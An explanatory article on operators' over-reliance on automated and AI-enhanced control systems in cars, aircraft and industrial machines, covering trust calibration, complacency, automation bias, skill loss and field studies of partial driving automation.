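# Over-reliance on AI-enhanced control systems in vehicles, aircraft and machinery

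## What is an AI-enhanced control system, and when is reliance on one excessive?

An AI-enhanced control system is a control system for a car, aircraft or industrial machine that has at least one learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The operator, who may be a driver, pilot, ship's officer or machine worker, usually remains responsible for supervising the machine. Over-reliance means that the operator leaves more of the task to the system, and checks it less, than its reliability in the present conditions justifies.

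Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary for this problem through work on conventional automation, mainly autopilots and plant controllers, well before road vehicles used learned software. The vocabulary carries over fairly well, but learned components make it harder for anyone, including the manufacturer, to know in advance where the system will fail.

### The control loop

An automatic controller repeats four steps, often many times a second. It senses (takes measurements), interprets (uses them to estimate the situation), decides (selects a response) and acts (for example, moves a brake, rudder or robot arm). The action changes the situation, and the sensors measure the result in the next cycle.

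Ford's BlueCruise, which steers a car and controls its speed on motorways, is an example documented in detail in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It uses five radars, a camera behind the windscreen, satellite positioning with a detailed road map, a torque sensor in the steering and a second camera aimed at the driver's face. Software combines the radar and camera signals (called fusion) to estimate where the lane runs and what is ahead. Other software then chooses a speed and a steering correction, and the car's motors and brakes carry them out.

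Learned components are most often used in the interpreting step. In a car, a neural network trained on labelled road images marks the regions of a camera frame that probably contain vehicles or pedestrians, each with a confidence score. In an aircraft, a similar network can find the runway in a camera image and estimate the aircraft's position relative to it. Airbus flight-tested automatic landings with image recognition in a project it concluded in 2020. In a factory, a network can locate one part in a jumbled bin and output a suggested grip point for a robot. In all three cases, conventional code can still do the rest, including issuing the motor commands.

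Researchers are also adding learned components to the deciding step. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) surveys experimental systems in which language models help to plan manoeuvres, consult other software and talk to the driver. In some of these systems, a separate component keeps the authority to move the car.

### What sets a learned component apart

With conventional control software, engineers can write down what the program should do and then test it against that description. For example, above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control (the function that holds a set speed and following distance) does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the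 traffic behind. Whether or not the rule is a good one, it can be stated in a sentence, so a tester can check it and a manual could include it, although the owner's manual for these cars did not.

No comparable specification exists for "there is a vehicle in this image". Nobody can list everything that a vehicle may look like from behind, at night, in rain, with a bicycle rack over its lights, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The examples replace the specification, so testers have no complete description to check the network against. Because behaviour depends on the training data, a network trained on few images of overturned lorries may give a low score to an overturned lorry on the road. Retraining it to fix that weakness can unintentionally change its output on other images.

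Reading the program does not help much either. A trained network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and an engineer usually cannot identify the ones that will make it miss a particular lorry. Developers therefore find most failures by trying inputs and looking at the results. Conventional software differs partly in degree, since large hand-written programs also fail in ways that surprise their programmers. But an engineer who finds a fault in a rule can usually say which other situations the rule covers, which is much harder with a network.

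### Reliability depends on the operating conditions

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time or distance under stated conditions. If failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per hour, the probability of getting through *t* hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A hypothetical system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 99.9% chance of completing a one-hour trip without failure. Over 500 hours, perhaps a year of heavy driving, that chance drops to about 61%. Roughly four in ten drivers would therefore experience at least one failure, even though each would have been right to expect none on any given trip.

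The operating conditions in the definition matter as much as the number, because λ can differ by orders of magnitude from one set of conditions to another. These conditions are the roads, weather, speeds or tasks for which a system is designed, which engineers call its operational design domain. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, works hands-free only on motorways that Ford has approved and that have detailed maps, at up to 80 mph, with visible lane markings on both sides. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works on any type of road at up to 113 mph.

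A system can miss hazards even within those limits. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence to brake when high speed, darkness and manoeuvring traffic are combined. These conditions can occur together on an approved road. The dashboard shows when a system will switch on, but not whether it will catch every hazard in those conditions.

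A system's operating conditions also include the purpose it is meant for. The aviation journalist Learmount reported a concern that pilots would use a terrain-warning system's display to navigate along valleys instead of using the approved approach aids. A display that is accurate enough for warnings may not be accurate enough for navigation.

### Levels of automation, and why Level 2 makes the driver a monitor

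The usual scale of driving automation for cars has six levels. It comes from the engineering society SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which regulators have widely adopted.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained control; it may warn or brake briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches |
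| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and takes over without being asked |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in its operating conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole task in its operating conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Need not be available to drive |
| 5 | Does the whole task wherever a human could drive | Need not be available to drive |

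*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) describes Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4 and explains why Level 5 remains so hard to reach.

For over-reliance, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Besides steering and controlling speed, driving requires watching for hazards, such as a ladder in the lane, and noticing when the system has missed one. At Level 3, the system must do both and ask the driver for help in time. At Level 2, or partial automation, both tasks remain with the driver. The system will usually brake for the ladder, but it is not required to warn the driver when it has missed one. The driver is therefore the only dependable check on the system's failures, even though the system does most of the physical work.

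Feng points out that flexible reasoning in the software does not determine who performs the driving task or who serves as the fallback. A car that uses a language model as its planner can be at Level 2, while a much simpler car can be at Level 3 on a few motorways at low speed.

The job of monitoring an automated system is also becoming more common. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that carmakers are moving back from Level 3, where the manufacturer is liable while the system drives, to hands-free Level 2 systems, where the driver remains responsible. Level 3 options cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. BMW is withdrawing its system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class.

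In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels: assistance to a human (Level 1), human-machine teaming (Level 2) and advanced automation, in which the system decides and acts largely by itself (Level 3). These levels do not correspond to SAE's, and EASA is still writing the rules for them.

### Trust, reliance and the match with capability

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will do its task, while reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system and checking it less. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines, describes several steps between the two. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, which Lee and See call trust. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour only if circumstances permit. A pilot may trust the autopilot but fly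 by hand because setting it up would take longer than the manoeuvre. Another may doubt the autopilot but leave it on because she is overloaded. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance by itself. Feng also treats readiness as separate, since a person can be happy to delegate but unable to resume control.

Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match capability. They plot trust against capability and call trust calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Two further concepts, resolution and specificity, are useful for cars. Resolution is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. A driver who trusts the system equally on an empty motorway at noon and in roadworks at night has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Specificity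 is whether trust attaches to a particular function. A hundred hours of faultless lane-keeping are good evidence about lane-keeping but almost none about how the system handles stopped vehicles. Feng raises the possibility, as a question for research rather than a finding, that a conversational assistant could make trust less specific, with good route advice leading drivers to trust the steering more.

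Calibration is a sound aim, but it does not solve the problem at Level 2, where a driver can judge the system accurately and still supervise it too little. If a system handles all but one hazard in ten thousand, well-calibrated trust in it is very high, and high trust makes people stop watching. However good the system becomes, the driver still has the same duty to watch, because the remaining hazard may kill someone.

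### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 paper that still supplies much of the field's terminology, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse, a term that fits partial automation closely, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

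The NTSB builds on the same paper in its report on BlueCruise, which defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it is not designed. The investigators found over-reliance in both of the fatal crashes they examined. Their test compares the operator's behaviour with the supervision the system requires and the uses it is designed for. A test based on the system's actual reliability is stricter in one respect, because it also covers a system that performs worse than its design suggests. Under either test, a driver who reads messages for ten minutes has over-relied on the system even if they get home safely.

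Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who ignore how rare the real danger is. Suppose a warning sounds for 99% of real hazards and 1% of harmless situations, and one situation in 10,000 is a real hazard. A million situations would then include 100 hazards, 99 of which set off the alarm, and 999,900 harmless situations, about 10,000 of which also set it off. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the genuine one. Ford's 65 mph rule addresses the same problem by reducing false braking, but it leaves a gap in protection that only an attentive driver can fill.

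Relying too little on automation can also kill people. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) recounts that US regulators made terrain warnings compulsory for airliners in 1974, and collision warnings in 1993, because crews kept flying working aircraft into hills and into each other. These systems protect only crews that heed them. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people aboard. Investigators found that the captain had switched off the terrain warning after it sounded, assuming a fault in its database. The warning system was conventional automation and it was working, so advice to trust the machine less would not have helped him.

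### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures require. Automation bias is following an automated cue or recommendation instead of checking other available information. Suppose a foundry uses a camera and a neural network to find cracked castings. An inspector is complacent if she stops looking at the castings that pass and so misses a crack that the network missed. She shows automation bias if she scraps a sound casting because the screen shows a crack, when she could easily have examined the casting herself.

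In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues based an experiment on this distinction. Participants first worked with an aid that repeatedly functioned correctly. It then failed, either by giving wrong advice, which tests for automation bias, or by giving none when it should have, which tests for complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the separate studies of the two and proposed a single model based on attention. It found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The two may well share a cause, but they pose different design problems, because a designer can present a wrong recommendation with more context, while a missing alarm gives the operator nothing to react to.

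### Who could check, and what each can see

To match their reliance to a system's reliability, operators need to know how reliable it is, which is hard to judge from their position. A driver can see whether the system is on and how her own car behaves on the roads she uses, but not the confidence score behind a braking decision, the missed hazards that happened to cause no harm, or the record of the same software in other cars.

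An employer such as an airline or a factory sees more because it can pool incidents across many machines and operators, and airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data. But employers rarely see the training data or the maker's internal tests. Private drivers have no employer to do this checking for them.

Before sale, the maker knows the most about the system, including its design, training data, test results and known weak spots. After sale, what the maker learns depends on the data the machines send back. Ford's cars transmit data only with the owner's consent, and the NTSB found that the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. As a result, Ford learned late of crashes involving its own system.

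An independent assessor can test the finished product without relying on the maker's claims. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, runs trials in which another vehicle comes into view only two or three seconds before a collision. Such tests can expose weaknesses not mentioned in any manual, but they cover a limited set of situations, and the assessor can inspect the software only as far as the maker or the law allows.

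A regulator can demand information from every maker and compare their answers, but it still depends on what the vehicles record. The NTSB found no US federal requirement to record data on partial automation, and concluded that the crash data reaching the national road-safety regulator is probably incomplete. In one of its two BlueCruise investigations, the car's automation module had kept data from only the last two seconds before impact, which was too little to establish when the vehicle in front had changed lanes, and therefore how long the driver had to see the stopped car.

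## How does dependence on automated control build up?

Dependence on an automated system tends to build up in small steps, most of which look reasonable at the time. For example, a commuter whose new car has partial automation watches it closely in the first week because she does not yet know what it will do. It keeps its lane every day, so she starts to look at her phone on straight stretches, and nothing bad happens. She also steers and brakes less, so she gets less practice at judging gaps and noticing when traffic ahead bunches up. On the day the system misses a stopped lorry, she is looking elsewhere, knows little about the traffic around her and is out of practice.

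The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. Field studies have recorded drivers looking away from the road more, and researchers have tested airline pilots' skills in detail. The evidence that drivers lose skill comes mostly from their own accounts.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this sequence long before cars could steer themselves. It covers conventional automation in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs are harder for someone who no longer runs the process.

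Bainbridge argues that the sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may perform like a novice. A practised operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. The out-of-practice expert may also struggle to tell whether a swinging pressure gauge means a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction. And he usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal running.

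An operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic controller within seconds has no time for that.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet the company asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right.

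A controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, for instance, the controller opens a valve wider and the flow reading stays normal. The operator sees a problem only when the valve cannot open any further, and by then the pipe is nearly blocked.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training, because ordinary work no longer provides practice. She also reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Most of the paper is argument rather than measurement. The half-hour limit also does not apply directly to motorway driving, where there is more to look at than on a control panel.

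### Out of the loop

Psychologists and engineers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have in resuming control of a process that a machine has been running. The difficulty comes partly from rusty skills and partly from a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

Someone driving by hand picks up much of her awareness of the road and traffic because she has to watch the lane and the gap ahead in order to steer and brake. She may feel through the wheel that the road is slippery, and she remembers the van that has been edging out because it affected her last decision. When the system makes those decisions, she can still look at the same things, but the car will carry on whether she does or not. If she needs three seconds to put down her phone and work out what is happening,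 a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres before she is ready. She can grab the wheel sooner, but she would still have to check whether the next lane is clear.

### How drivers change over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has run several field trials with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Volunteers use a car as their own for about a month while cameras record them. In an early trial, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, the carmaker's partial automation system. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in the video coding. Because the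 trial had only ten drivers, the 17 is best read as "much more often".

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to 29 people, in groups of 10, 10 and 9, who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers estimated the odds that a driver would be doing something distracting with eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating, or would have both hands off the wheel. They compared these odds under Pilot Assist with those under manual driving and cruise control alone, and the odds in the first two weeks with those in the last two.

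In the last two weeks of the study, drivers were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than without automation. The odds with Pilot Assist had risen since the first two weeks in groups A and B, while in group C they were high from the start and stayed high. Drivers in group C were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

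The trial cannot show why group C was different, because its cars had newer lane-centring software and attention reminders than group A's, and the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on motorways. Reagan and colleagues suggest that driving often on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to relax sooner. The comparison with manual driving is also limited because drivers chose when to switch the system on. They may have chosen quieter stretches, where they would have been tempted by their phones anyway.

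A second trial, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), shows in more detail what drivers learn. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot monitored attention mainly by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent visual warning, then added tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, 98% of which ended at the silent stage.

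| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent warnings per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles (estimated) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of warning episodes that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Silent warnings rose by 26% while escalated ones fell by 64%. The drivers had learned roughly how long they could let go of the wheel, and they responded to the silent warning before it became audible, usually by nudging the wheel. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body. Someone who counted only the escalated warnings would think the drivers had become more attentive.

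The researchers coded behaviour only during warnings and for ten seconds before and after each one, so the trial does not show how attentive drivers were the rest of the time. About half of the silent warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so a warning does not prove inattention. The fall in escalated warnings is based on only 72 events, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

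### Does supervising take more effort than driving?

A study by University of Utah researchers for the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) appears to point the other way. The researchers trained 30 people with no experience of automation on one of five Level 2 cars. The participants then drove two stretches of motorway with and without automation while doing a reaction task. In the standard version of this task, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds, and slower or missed responses suggest that driving is taking up more mental capacity. The results suggested a higher workload under Level 2, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that drivers may pay more attention to the road when they are supervising the car.

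The participants then commuted in the cars for six to eight weeks. Over that time, system warnings became more frequent and the drivers took up more side tasks. When they repeated the test, their workload under automation had fallen on the easier road.

Both sets of results can be true because they concern different behaviour at different times. The reaction task measures mental effort, while the IIHS cameras recorded eyes and hands. A driver may work hard to supervise an unfamiliar system in a test session, but may have largely stopped supervising it a month later on the way to work.

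*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) supports this reading. Across 41 studies with 1,482 participants, it found no significant overall difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers looked away more and did more side tasks under automation. It also mentions an earlier study in which worse results on the reaction task were taken as a sign of lower workload, presumably because a driver with too little to do loses focus. The Utah result is therefore weak evidence that supervising is hard work.

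In the Utah study, drivers did more side tasks as the weeks passed whether or not the automation was on, so the researchers suspected that people were simply getting comfortable in the car. This may explain part of the change over time in the Volvo trial too, but it does not explain the gap between automated and manual driving, which the pooled studies also show.

### Which skills last and which fade

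The most detailed evidence on skill comes from conventional automation in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off.

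The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls. When they flew the arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times in 48, compared with four in 48 on autopilot.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, which tracks the route and draws the map, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio-navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture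 is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with a lagging altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and those five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

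These results seem to support Bainbridge's worry about unused knowledge, but hand skills held up better than she expected. Casner and colleagues point out that hand skills last only if people first learn them thoroughly, so the result may not apply to future pilots who train with less hand flying. They also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which suggests that following along with the computer may preserve the skill. The experiment did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who still navigated the old way, so the decay is an inference from their strong initial training. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out mistakes, although a real colleague would.

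For drivers, the evidence is much thinner. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone. Many said they had come to rely on parking aids and had lost confidence without them. One man said his wife could no longer reverse-park properly in a loan car that had no camera. The interviews did not test the drivers' skills. The same article cites an earlier study in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving, so the habit may persist without the automation.

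### More automation, worse recovery

If Bainbridge is right, the more of a task a machine has been doing, the less well operators should recover when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, most of them with students on simulated tasks. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given step of the control loop or extended to a later step. They then calculated rank correlations, where +1 means the outcome always improves with more automation and −1 means it always gets worse.

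| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared systems that only inform the operator with systems that also select the action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 deserves little weight because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. Partial automation in a car goes well beyond informing the driver, since it both chooses the steering correction and makes it.

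The method was coarse because it recorded whether each difference was statistically significant but not how large it was. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection, doubting that such experimental data can be used to predict performance in complex workplaces, which in their view differ in kind from simple systems. That is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a particular cockpit or car, but the direction of the effect still matches what Bainbridge's argument predicts.

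### When better automation makes the pair less safe

For safety, the failures that matter are the ones that neither the machine nor the person handles. If the automation fails *f* times per mile and the driver misses a share *m* of those failures, then

unhandled failures per mile = f × m

In a hypothetical example, a system fails once per 1,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect trouble, misses 1% of the failures. One failure per 100,000 miles then goes unhandled. The maker improves the system so that it fails only once per 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and now misses 20% of the failures, so one per 50,000 miles goes unhandled. The car and driver together are now half as safe, even though the automation is ten times more reliable.

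A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would have encountered about ten failures in that time with the old system, but encounters about one with the new system. She therefore has less reason to watch it and less practice at taking over.

The improved system leaves fewer failures unhandled than the original only if the driver misses fewer than 10% of them. If she missed 5%, there would be one unhandled failure per 200,000 miles, half the original rate. If she stopped watching altogether, there would be one per 10,000 miles, ten times the original rate. To match the original system and driver without a driver's help, a system would have to fail no more than once per 100,000 miles. Until the system is that reliable, an improvement can make unhandled failures more or less frequent, depending on how fast the driver's attention falls. A maker that counts only the automation's own failures would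 report a tenfold gain for the improved system however many failures the driver missed.

### How organisations lock dependence in

Unlike private drivers, employees often cannot choose to switch the system off, because their employer has reorganised the work around it. If a factory replaces three machine operators with one person supervising three automated lines, that person cannot run a failed line by hand without leaving the other two, however skilled she is. If the factory has also promised deliveries at the speed of the automated lines, slowing down to practise manual operation or check the machines means missing orders.

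In aviation, company policies and the growth of long-haul flying have left pilots with fewer opportunities to fly by hand. None of the 16 pilots in the 747 study reported practising, even occasionally, how to navigate by radio beacons without the computer's route to refer to. They had little reason to practise this on a normal flight.

Removing the manual fallback increases dependence further. Bainbridge warned that operators highly practised with computer displays may be in serious trouble if they lose those displays in an emergency, and she passed on a suggestion to keep directly wired instruments for the main readings. A company that removes the old gauges and hand valves to save on maintenance gives up that option. This matters less for a process that can shut down cheaply and safely than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong.

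Operators do not always welcome this. Bainbridge describes monitoring without the chance to keep up one's skills as "very boring but very responsible" work. She knew of one automated plant where the operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

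## Why do operators trust a system they have not checked?

Some operators depend on a machine because their employer gives them no other way to do the job. Private drivers can switch their systems off, yet most let the car steer without having seen a test result for it. This has several causes, some of which researchers have tested in experiments, though at least one is still a guess.

### Checking costs effort and rarely pays

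Suppose a car's partial automation makes one dangerous mistake per 10,000 miles, and its driver, travelling at 60 mph, looks up every five seconds to check on it. She checks 12 times a mile, or 120,000 times for each mistake. If *p* is the chance that a check catches a mistake, *L* the loss this avoids and *c* the cost of looking up, then a check is worth making when

p × L > c

If one check in 120,000 prevents a crash, checking is worthwhile when a crash is more than 120,000 times as bad as looking up from a phone, which it surely is when the crash may kill someone. But the driver's own experience is of many thousands of slightly tiresome checks that find nothing, and no penalty for the ones she skips.

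Bainbridge's point that even motivated people cannot keep watching for long has held up. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) draws much the same conclusion from decades of research.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people miss failures because automation has made them complacent. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to notice themselves.

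For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine was constant caught an average of about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine alternated. The 33% average includes the people whose routine detected only about 56% of malfunctions. People may therefore stop checking a machine that performs consistently, even if it performs poorly.

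When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because other tasks competed for their attention. This may also explain why an earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic control display, which also involved only monitoring, found no drop in detection when a computer helped people spot conflicts.

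Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not remove it.

### Was the inattention a mistake?

In 2000 Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". An operator with several tasks ought to look only occasionally at one that a machine handles well, and anyone who looks occasionally will sometimes miss something. If a failure stays visible for 10 seconds and the operator glances at the gauges every 30 seconds, she will catch about a third of the failures. That may be the best she can do without neglecting her other tasks. To call her complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that. The 1993 experiment counted detected failures instead. *Complacency*, an article by the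 aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Bagheri and Jamieson later built the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the way with the lowest penalty. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high had monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than the others' monitoring, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But those people also became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency, since a person who is growing complacent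 should get worse.

The objection weakens the case for the label more than it weakens the result, which is that a busy person with a steady machine is likely to miss its failures. All the groups in the main 1993 experiment had the same manual tasks, and the people with the changing routine still caught far more failures. Those with the steady routine could presumably have done so too, unless the extra looking would have worsened their tracking or fuel management.

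How much monitoring is optimal also depends on the harm a missed malfunction could do. Missing one in a PC simulation hurts nobody, but missing one on a motorway may kill someone in another car. A driver could divide her attention in the way that is best for her and still monitor the system far too little to keep the people around her safe. Moray and Inagaki's argument is a good reason not to blame the operator, but it does not show that the arrangement is safe.

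### Following a machine in an emergency

People sometimes follow a machine even after seeing it go wrong. Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2016 by staging an emergency. A robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it took a roundabout route through the wrong room. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the meeting room door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the marked door they had used to enter the building.

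All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up trial, it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. In the group's earlier computer simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suggested that under time pressure the robot, which was labelled as an emergency guide, had become a kind of authority figure.

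Participants may have had other reasons for following the robot. The smoke was in the hallway, so it was reasonable to move away from it. People in a university experiment may also assume that the organisers would not send them into a fire, and so have trusted the organisers more than the robot. The experiment did not test a human guide or a plain arrow for comparison, so it cannot show that people followed the guide because it was a robot.

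Even so, the result suggests that one visible error may not cure over-reliance. A pilot or driver with a few seconds to act has little time to weigh an instruction, and following it is quickest. A second person may not help much, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. It also reports that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

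### What drivers believe about their cars

Many drivers are wrong about what the system does. The most useful collection of evidence is the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), for which the National Centre for Social Research reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Only one of the studies took place in the UK, and the surveys used convenience samples, such as Tesla or Volvo drivers, so the percentages below do not describe drivers in general.

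Some drivers believed that adaptive cruise control responds to traffic lights. In a survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot, which relies on cameras, could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Not knowing this is less dangerous than being sure that it can, but a driver who has never thought about it has no reason to slow down. Using a system does not reliably correct such beliefs. In a study of 50 drivers in everyday traffic, some complained that the car had failed to react when another car cut in sharply, although the system was not designed to react in that situation.

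Errors about responsibility were common too. In one survey of Tesla owners and non-owners, about 20% of respondents thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on, even though the car displays a message telling them to keep hold of it. In an American road study that compared a partial mode with a fully automated one, only 10% of participants correctly understood both modes and who was responsible for what in each. Renault employees in a French simulator study felt the car would manage by itself when they drove hands-free, whereas holding the wheel made them feel responsible.

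Drivers may not notice these gaps in their knowledge. In two studies, they rated their understanding highly but then did poorly on a test, particularly on questions about the system's limits. A Chinese study found that self-ratings and test scores broadly agreed, although its researchers cautioned that the scoring methods differed.

A driver cannot easily tell from a car's behaviour whether she needs to watch the road. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes US government guidance from 2018, which acknowledges that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look identical to the average driver. Only the Level 2 system requires her to watch the road.

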